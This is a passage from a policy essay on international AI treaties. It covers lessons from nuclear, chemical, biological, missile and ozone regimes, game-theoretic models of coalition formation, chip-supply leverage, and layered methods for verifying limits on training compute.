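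Better detection would have changed little in North Korea's case. Inspectors had the essential finding fourteen years before its first nuclear test, but no government was willing to impose a penalty severe enough to change its behavior. The 1994 deal looks better than its reputation if the alternative was leaving the reactor running, since it delayed plutonium production for longer than any sanction did. But nobody used that time to settle the original question of the missing plutonium.

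IAEA inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007 and left for the last time in April 2009. The agency now works from satellite images and open sources. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports a new building with room for up to 28 centrifuge cascades, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports another extension, whose exterior was finished by late October.

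The IAEA still formally has the right to special inspections, but Kelley argues that it has forfeited this right in practice, having used it only in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Asking for one now amounts to an accusation, so the agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which let both sides pretend that nothing is wrong.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) uses it as one of five case studies of security agreements, and it is the clearest failure among them. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, ran a secret biological weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed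 more than 50,000 people and produced large stocks of anthrax and smallpox, some of it intended for intercontinental missiles.

Other governments had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory but had no right to inspect it. The full scale of the programme came out only after two of its scientists defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first informed witness to leave, went to Britain in 1989, after sixteen years of cheating, and Ken Alibek went to the United States in 1992.

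No sanctions followed. Members had already agreed to send each other annual reports on their laboratories, and in 1991 they asked a group of experts to study verification. The United States rejected the resulting draft protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons. An American ambassador objected that a cheating member could still hide significant work at sites it had lawfully left undeclared, and the government also worried about companies' secrets. AI developers could raise both objections, which are hard to satisfy together because inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating could also reveal secrets.

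### Syria and the vetoes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears to correct these problems. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can visit any member at short notice. A member that accuses another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection", which the accused cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council within twelve hours can stop it. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

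Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and a joint OPCW-UN mission had shipped the last of them out of the country by June 2014. Syrian forces continued to use chlorine and undeclared sarin afterwards. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, a joint OPCW-UN team took under seven months to conclude that the government was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate a few weeks later.

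The members responded by bypassing the Security Council. In June 2018 they voted to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of attacks, and in April 2021 they suspended Syria's vote and other privileges. Wasil and colleagues still judged the matter largely unresolved in 2024. The Assad government fell that December, and the authorities who replaced it promised to cooperate with inspectors.

This was still a partial success. Chemical stockpiles roughly follow the sum rule, so destroying 1,300 tonnes greatly reduced the remaining danger. If one hidden batch could have caused a global catastrophe, the same result would have been nearly worthless.

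### Missiles, and members who defected inside the rules

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 and inspected each other's bases until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having secretly tested a banned cruise missile. American officials later said that the tests began in about 2008. They said Russia had flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and only over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Either kind of test could pass as legal on its own.

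Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. The United States protested for five years and then withdrew in August 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, especially monitoring from satellites and other national sources. That seems a fair judgement of detection. But nobody redesigned the regime in response, and the only serious penalty available was to end the treaty, which also freed the violator from it.

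Wasil and colleagues add two cases in which Russia weakened an agreement more openly. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022, and suspended its participation the following February over Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could still confirm that the other was doing so. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls, makes every decision by consensus. Russia has used its vote to block updates to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it.

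### The ozone layer and the Chinese foam makers

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. From 1990 it also barred members from importing CFCs from non-members, which made staying outside expensive. Every state in the UN had joined by 2009, and members were supposed to have stopped nearly all CFC production by 2010.

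In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter, although reported production was close to zero. Air samples from remote stations showed that the gas's concentration was falling only about half as fast as before. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews in which 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the increase, to eastern China. Researchers could not locate the source of the rest because much of the world had no station near enough.

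The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to around their level before the rise. It took about six years to expose the violation and little more than one to stop most of it, without sanctions. The members have since looked for ways to fill the gaps in the monitoring network.

This had the best outcome of the cases, and it was easy to resolve. The cheats were companies saving money on foam, and their government gained almost nothing from protecting them. The gas also mixes into air that anyone can sample, so evidence could be gathered without access to any factory.

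### What a good record proves

Baker reviewed these nuclear and missile regimes and the bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each type has had no known major failure: comprehensive safeguards agreements plus Additional Protocols for the NPT, the inspection treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the worldwide sensor network for tests. Their weaker predecessors did fail. Seven non-nuclear states pursued nuclear weapons while NPT members, and comprehensive safeguards agreements on their own exposed only North Korea's programme. Even so, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while still a member.

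The comparison is encouraging, but it rests on little evidence. Baker points out that states have hardly ever tried to cheat against the strong systems. If there were three attempts and inspectors had an even chance of catching each, they would still catch all three one time in eight. Any attempt that went undetected would also be missing from the data.

Iran is the one known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons under an Additional Protocol, and it shows another way for a strong system to fail. IAEA inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites, so the protocol worked. But in 2018 the United States left the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's programme, while the IAEA was still certifying that Iran complied. The agency has had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear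 watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran now refuses to discuss monitoring while it is under threat of further attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how to interpret good compliance records. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes wrote in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their treaties because they negotiated the terms themselves, following a settled rule saves effort, and open breach is embarrassing. Most violations, in their view, come from vague wording, weak administration or changes that take longer than planned. They therefore recommend clarifying the rule, publishing information and helping the struggling state. They argue against sanctions, which they say burden the states that impose them and rarely work.

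George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They thought compliance records were good because the treaties required little. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while others comply, and the stronger the enforcement has to be.

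A simple model illustrates why the compliance rate does not show how strong enforcement is. In this model, the gain from cheating on a treaty of depth d is d², and the expected penalty is 9, so states will obey any treaty up to a depth of 3. If they sign only treaties they expect to hold, an observer will see perfect compliance. If the penalty were 1, they would sign nothing deeper than 1, and the observer would still see perfect compliance.

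The cases partly support each side. According to Baker, American intelligence expected Russia to obey SORT, a 2002 arms treaty with no verification of its own, because Russia could not afford a larger arsenal. This is the kind of treaty Downs and his co-authors had in mind. The Montreal Protocol supports the other side. In 1995, Russia and several of its neighbours told the other members that they could not end CFC production on time. The members arranged money to close the Russian plants, which a threat of punishment would not have provided, and the plants had closed by the end of 2000. The violations by Iraq, North Korea and Biopreparat, however, were deliberate, and administrative help would not have stopped them.

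This disagreement resembles the difference between the two games described earlier. Chayes and Chayes describe players who want to comply if others do, whereas Downs, Rocke and Barsoom describe a prisoner's dilemma that gets worse as the stakes rise. An AI treaty that required only the safety tests companies already run would probably have an excellent compliance record. A cap on capability would require a much larger change from whichever state expected to win the race, and the record of treaties that require little change is no evidence that states would keep it.

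### Which lessons transfer to AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | INF missiles | CFCs | Large AI training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility of the activity | Large plants, lasting radioactive traces | Low, fits in ordinary factories and laboratories | High during flight tests | High in the air, but hard to locate | Data centres visible, computation hidden |
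| Breakout time | Months with enriched material, years without | Weeks to months | Years | Months, with harm over decades | Weeks to months with enough chips, years without |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Two states | High at first, then lower | Very high for chips, low for algorithms |
| Civilian value | Substantial | Very high for the underlying science | None | High until substitutes arrived | Very high and growing |
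| Role of private firms | Mostly under state control | Large in chemicals and drugs | Contractors | Main producers | Lead the field |
| Gain from cheating | Very large | Moderate | Modest | Cheaper foam | Possibly decisive |

AI resembles nuclear technology in that supply is concentrated and the potential gain is large, but it is closer to biology in how little an outsider can see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools. Nuclear inspectors could swab a wall and find uranium years after the work had stopped, but a finished training run leaves no comparable residue in a data centre.

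Some lessons still apply despite these differences. Most importantly, an inspectorate needs authority over undeclared sites from the start, because Iraq worked in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter. Comparing a site's declared purpose with its infrastructure should also work for AI. The power supply at Tarmiya was wrong for a transformer factory, and a warehouse with the cooling equipment of a supercomputer would be just as hard to explain. The calutrons show that inspectors should not watch only the efficient route to a forbidden goal, since a state that wants a model badly enough may train it on old chips at several times the normal cost. The Russian missile tests suggest that inspectors should also assess the combined effect of activities that are each within the limits.

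Inspectors also need to use their rights of access regularly. The IAEA's special inspections and the OPCW's challenge inspections are strong powers that became almost unusable because invoking them meant starting a diplomatic crisis. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by visiting some randomly chosen undeclared sites every month, so that a visit doesn't imply suspicion.

The timetable of the other regimes transfers worst to AI. They took about ten years to expose Iraq, sixteen to expose Biopreparat, and about six each to expose the Russian missile and the CFC-11. All of these exceed the 2.6 years that a hundredfold shortage of compute might hold a defector back. Even the eleven months that the IAEA needed to reach a finding on North Korea would have been too long for the ten states in the earlier example, which had only ten months.

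Repairing a regime's rules is even slower. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the model protocol. If the compute needed for a given performance falls 2.7-fold a year, it falls almost 400-fold in six years, so a rule written for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to cover runs of about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Nuclear inspectors have never faced this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kilograms, though critics think the true figure is several times lower. Powers that the IAEA could adopt by majority vote also spread much faster than those that each state had to ratify, which is a reason to let an AI agency change its thresholds and methods without a new treaty.

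Disarmament would also be harder to verify for AI. Inspectors removed enriched uranium from Iraq and could weigh what they had taken. Inspectors could confiscate AI chips in the same way, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can show that every copy has been deleted. Discovering a violation late might therefore be much less useful than it was in 1991.

The lessons of the Montreal Protocol mostly don't apply to AI, because countries would be giving up something more valuable. The protocol's trade measures worked on a product for which manufacturers had found substitutes, and nobody has a substitute for more capable AI. Its calm treatment of violations worked because China had little reason to defend its foam makers, whereas a government whose leading company broke an AI limit might well share the company's motive.

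Baker is more optimistic than this comparison suggests, at least about training that needs very many specialised chips. He argues that two preparations would reduce the main difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear negotiators managed: ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete system that members can strengthen later. The history supports him on the politics. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so it is conceivable that states would disclose the addresses of data centres. Every strong nuclear system also grew out of a weaker one.

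But those weak systems had decades to fail and improve, and Iraq came close to building a bomb during that time. The approach also works only if dangerous training requires enough chips to be noticed, and Anthropic's compute figures cast doubt on that. Baker's early system would still be worth building, but its members would have to start with powers that the IAEA acquired only after Iraq. They could not count on a failure as survivable as Iraq's to persuade them to add the remaining powers.

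## Making it pay to join and costly to stay outside

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, so each government has to see joining an oversight institution as worthwhile, even if it would do best by avoiding restraint while every other government accepted it. Economists have studied this problem mostly for climate change. They have found that purely voluntary agreements tend to do poorly, and that agreements do better when they withhold something valuable from outsiders. An AI agreement could most obviously withhold chips.

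### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels, where each firm benefits from the high price but would rather let the others restrict their output.

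In a small example, ten identical states each choose an amount of restraint, q. The payoff formula comes from *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017), and the numbers are illustrative. Each unit of restraint by any state adds 1 to every state's payoff, and a state's own restraint subtracts q²/2 from its payoff. A state acting alone chooses q = 1, because more restraint would lower its payoff. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k of them, so each member chooses q = k. Total restraint is then k² from the members plus 10 − k from the outsiders.

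| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Coalitions of two or three states hold, but larger ones lose members. When a state leaves, the others reduce their own restraint too, which punishes it a little. Leaving a coalition of three lowers total restraint by 4 units and saves the departing state 4 in costs, so it breaks even. Leaving a coalition of ten lowers total restraint by 18 units but saves the departing state 49.5.

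Full cooperation would give the ten states 500 in total, against 95 with no agreement. A coalition of three raises the total to 143, achieving about 12 per cent of the possible gain. With twenty states, the stable coalition still has three members, but it achieves 3 per cent of the possible gain. Barrett found the same pattern, with voluntary agreements achieving little when many countries share the problem. In other versions of his model large coalitions do form, but only where full cooperation would gain little over no agreement.

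*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) derives a rule for countries that differ only in population. A country gains by joining if the other members together have at most twice its population. Suppose the same rule applied to the ten states with 100 units of compute, using compute in place of population. State A (40 units) and state B (28) would each join the other. Each of the eight small states has 4 units and would join only if the other members together held 8 or less. A and B hold 68, so all eight would stay out. This gives some support to starting with the United States and China, and suggests that other states will need an inducement.

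The model fits AI imperfectly. It adds up everyone's restraint, but one reckless project might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A state that believed its own departure would cause one would have a strong reason to stay. But a state that races while others hold back may not only save costs, as in climate policy, but also gain a lead over them. The model also assumes that members keep their promises. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that staying out and cheating are separate forms of free riding, and that most models deal with only one.

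### Waiting until enough states have ratified

Negotiators can specify that the treaty binds nobody until a set number of states have ratified it. Suppose the ten states set the number at ten, and the treaty lapses if membership falls below it. Each member now gets 50 by staying and 9.5 by leaving, so nobody leaves. If they set the number at eight, each of the eight members gets 34 by staying and 9.5 by leaving. The two outsiders get 65.5 each, and either would get only 41.5 by joining, so membership stops at eight and every state would prefer to be one of the two outsiders.

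The weakness is that the other states would lose by carrying out their threat to let the treaty lapse. If one of the ten leaves, the other nine get 9.5 each by letting it lapse and 41.5 each by keeping it. A state that expects them to keep it will leave and get 81.5. Barrett's second model therefore includes only punishments that the other states would not want to renegotiate when the time came. It also implies that agreements among many countries achieve little.

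The threat to end an agreement if one member leaves is more believable for a limit on dangerous AI, at least between the largest powers. If China left, the United States would probably gain little from continuing to hold back alone, so China could expect the agreement to collapse. A clause that binds neither country until both have ratified would be credible for the same reason. The same clause would be much less credible for a state with 4 units of compute, since the others would plainly be better off continuing without that state.

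### Clubs, and what happens when outsiders hit back

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed linking climate policy to trade. Club members set a minimum carbon price at home and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. A coalition that started with the countries that had binding Kyoto Protocol targets also fell apart when there were no penalties.

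In his example, with no tariff and a carbon price of $25 a ton, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out also costs it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining brings in another $36.7 billion, mainly from its own tariffs on countries still outside. The tariff therefore turns an $8.2 billion advantage for staying out into a $44.1 billion advantage for joining. Most of that change comes from taxing outsiders, and this income would shrink as they joined.

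Tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent brought nearly every region into a club with a carbon price of $25. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in all of them. Raising the carbon price makes compliance much more expensive without a similar increase in what the tariff costs outsiders. An AI club would face the same difficulty. Losing access to chips might persuade a government to accept safety tests, but probably not to give up a technology it expects to be decisive.

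Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because the treaty would amend trade law to forbid it. Hagen and Schneider dropped that assumption. The ten-state case shows why the assumption matters. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 4 on each outsider without any loss to itself, and outsiders either accept this or do the same to each member. The table shows what a member gains by staying in.

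| Members | No penalties | Penalties on outsiders | Penalties and retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | −20 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 10.5 | −13.5 |
| 6 | −7.5 | 12.5 | −3.5 |
| 7 | −12 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | −17.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | −31.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If outsiders do not retaliate, a coalition of any size holds and grows until everyone has joined, but if they do, a coalition of six or fewer unravels. A member of a coalition of three, for example, faces seven hostile outsiders and would face only two hostile members if it left. Hagen and Schneider found such a threshold in their theory, and their simulation of world trade also suggested that retaliation greatly reduces the prospects for cooperation. They conclude that trade sanctions might complete a coalition that is already large but would hinder a small one. They also cite Böhringer and Rutherford, who found that even a trade war would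 not be a credible threat against the United States because its market power is too great.

The choice of founders matters a good deal. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a climate club could achieve between 33 and 68 per cent of the ideal cut in carbon emissions, depending on whether the European Union starts it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China.

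Withholding chips differs from a tariff in two ways. A modest tariff earns money for the country that charges it, whereas a chip ban means the seller loses a customer. When chips are scarce the seller can find another buyer, but in a glut its government would come under pressure to relax the ban. Outsiders also can't retaliate in kind, since hardly any of them make advanced chips, though they can withhold other goods. In 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Each government then suspended some of its measures for a year.

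### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues have written the full text of a treaty for an AI club, with the United States and China as founders. It has these main limits:

| Activity | Rule for members |
| --- | --- |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of models that predate the treaty | Forbidden |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with advance approval, monitoring and techniques from an approved list |
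| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Linked groups of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared and monitored sites |

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore cross the first threshold, but crossing the second would be impractical. Few individuals own so many chips, so the rule would not affect hobbyists.

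The ban would stop new training at the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the treaty's authority could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips and move them into declared sites. They would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient.

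In return, members keep their chips and can buy more. The draft sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders, which also covers chip-making machines. Members would need permission to sell outsiders any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including many unrelated to AI. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in members' data centres under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest the coalition could end this access too.

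Chip-making machines would be controlled more strictly than chips, even among members. A chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can supply a country for much longer, and a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Each sale would therefore need approval from the governing council, on which the United States and China would each have a veto. The council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips so that no member could stockpile them before withdrawing.

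This is a good bargain for a state with no leading AI company. It gives up training runs it was not going to do and keeps its access to hardware. The founders are in a different position because they would be excluding others. The United States would get little from membership except Chinese restraint and the means to verify it. China would get American restraint and legal access to chips that Washington currently denies it.

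That second benefit could be the strongest incentive available, but only if Washington makes it conditional on joining. Existing American controls limit China's access to chips whatever China does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to join. To change that, Washington would have to offer to lift the controls if China joined, and then trust inspectors to ensure that China used the chips only for permitted work.

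MIRI's *Summary* lays out a gradual path to the treaty. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would track chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and jointly test verification, and other countries would join once the agreement was binding. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is part of the second step. Nothing public suggests that either government intends to reach the last step.

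### Other ways to start

Middle powers could start a coalition without waiting for the United States and China. In one design, they would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. They would announce red lines in advance and respond to each breach together, first with tighter export controls and eventually with sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the members. The hope is that each superpower would eventually see joining as a way to isolate the other.

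The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan together easily meet the output threshold. But they have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

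A fifth of the world economy also looks low for a coalition that intends to penalise the rest. In the ten-state case with retaliation, a coalition needed seven members to survive. Control of particular goods could matter more than economic size. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, so those countries could seriously harm American AI companies. But they also depend on American software, components and, in two cases, military protection, so they seem unlikely to use this power except in desperation. The plan's designers accept that it works best early. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is close might tolerate complete isolation for a few years to get it.

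In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a new international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Trager and colleagues compare this to international aviation, where a country that doesn't meet safety standards can lose access to other countries' airports.

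Certification suits an institution whose members don't yet agree on how dangerous AI is. Standards can begin low and rise later, and no state has to accept a cap on capability. But the scheme's import ban looks hard to apply, because AI now helps make a very large share of goods and software, and customs officers can't see which model a supplier used. A ban broad enough to matter would also hit ordinary trade with any large country that stayed out. And because the scheme covers only civilian AI, a government could continue the most dangerous work in a military programme.

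Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in 2025, modelled on the NPT. It drops the import ban and restricts only chips. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This is easier to administer because officials have to track a few million chips rather than every product made using AI. Unlike MIRI, Belfield would let certified countries continue training frontier models, and he suggests a joint project led by the United States and its allies. This would make membership more attractive, but that project and China could continue to race each other, and the agreement would then serve mainly to keep other states out of the race.

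### Who controls the supply

Most countries cannot make advanced AI chips, so members can constrain these countries without their consent. Suppliers need to cooperate at only some stages of production.

| Stage | Who controls it |
| --- | --- |
| Design | American companies, above all Nvidia |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 per cent of the market |
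| High-bandwidth memory | Two or three companies, mostly in South Korea and the United States |
| Operation of data centres outside the United States | American companies, for 48 per cent of projects by value |

Most AI chips come from TSMC's five-nanometre family of processes, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave those plants. Taiwan's status complicates this, because China would not sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

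Withholding new chips doesn't affect the chips a country already has. One way to reach those chips is through the companies that run data centres, because a government can give orders to its own companies even when they operate abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries other than the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value. Among projects described as having AI uses, their share by value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all the projects and 5 per cent by value.

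These figures are rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in 2024, and relied on sources that contained little information about projects in China. They also could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value. American companies run three-quarters of the rest, but the unidentified operators are less likely to be American, since the researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies. They also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If the two measures were comparable, American law would apply in some form to about three-quarters of the total.

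An operator can cut off a customer within hours, much faster than waiting for chips to wear out. But a host government can give the operator orders and send police into the building. The power also belongs to the United States and not to any coalition. Other members might reasonably ask Washington to commit to using it only under the agreed rules. Otherwise they would be helping to enforce a system in which one member could cut off the rest, and they would have good reason to pay for their own data centres and chips.

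### What weakens the hold over chips

China's own chips are not yet a serious alternative for other countries, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and Chinese companies want all of them. But China has more than enough chips to ignore a limit like MIRI's. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the Horinger data centre could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. No export ban can hold China to such a limit, so a coalition that wants one needs China to join. Its membership would also stop Huawei from becoming the supplier to everyone who stays out.

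Smuggling matters more for smaller outsiders. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Renting probably now gives China more computing power than smuggling does, since it has access to about a million H100-equivalents through foreign cloud services. Renting should also be easier to stop, because the chips stay in known buildings and American companies run many of them. The US government's November limits on rented chips should reduce China's access, but it is too early to know by how much.

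Algorithmic progress is the most serious of the three problems, since nobody can stop an idea at a border. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods (an illustrative figure, as nobody knows the real one). At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, an outsider would need 32,000 H100s running for a year. The number falls as efficiency improves:

| Yearly efficiency gain | H100s needed now | After two years | After four years |
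| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 14,200 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 6 | 32,000 | 890 | 25 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. In this example, 1,000 chips could be enough for an outsider after about two years if efficiency grew sixfold a year, three years if it grew threefold, and eight and a half years if it grew by 50%.

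Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure themselves, as their main reason for restricting research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so members might be able to keep track of those within their borders. The latest evidence seems to strengthen the case for the restrictions, but it also makes the thresholds look less secure. On Kaplan's figures for Anthropic, some frontier models of 2026 were at most 100 times above MIRI's limit, and sixfold yearly gains would close that gap in about 2.6 years.

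## Detecting violations by several independent means

A cap on training runs can hold only if other members would notice someone breaking it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of noticing into two halves. (The lead author is the Baker who compared nuclear and missile regimes.) Members first declare their large data centres and what they have run in them. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declarations are true and that they leave nothing out. Each half contains two checks:

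- Accuracy. The member really ran the job that it declared.
- Compliance. The job, as declared, obeys the rules.
- Spare capacity. The declared data centres did no large jobs besides the declared ones.
- Hidden capacity. The member has no large data centres that it left off the list.

A careful cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest check. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would detect 90 per cent of violations in the first three categories but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres. The cheat then runs a 40 per cent risk of detection, and raising the other three figures to 99 per cent would not change that risk. However, a cheat could also combine small violations from each category. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check lower than the threshold for the rule itself.

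### Six layers of evidence

A verification layer is a largely independent way of getting evidence about compliance. Baker and colleagues describe six such layers, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from it | Readiness | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data each chip processed | Early versions exist, probably not secure against a state | A flaw or back door in the chip |
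| Network taps | What data passed between chips or servers | Designs and components | Encrypted data, or a route around the tap |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signs | Analysis methods incomplete | A violation smaller than the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon | A small, loyal or frightened team |
| Interviews | What employees give away | Could start soon | Convincing lies |
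| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts turn up | Already operating | Good secrecy |

Features inside the chips would give the fullest view. One, secure boot, stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and the approved software could make the chip sign a record of every job. Another, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. A government could use it to test a rival's model and learn only whether the model passed. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

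These features were never meant to settle disputes between hostile governments. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions during 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the design or the factory.

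Separate devices avoid the worst of this, because engineers can build them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. A network tap records a sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Recording all of the data, though, would require manufacturers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

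Sensors are simpler, but less precise. Inspectors rerun random pieces of a declared job on trusted chips to check the declared result. They then calculate whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity used. Ten thousand leading chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of peak speed. If the calculation has a 5 per cent margin of error (an illustrative figure), the owner could hide about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This hardly matters under a limit of 10²⁶, but it is six times the 10²⁴ that MIRI's draft treaty allows.

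Detection methods that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a hand-picked team of 20. It is doubtful, however, that people would decide independently if they all feared the same police.

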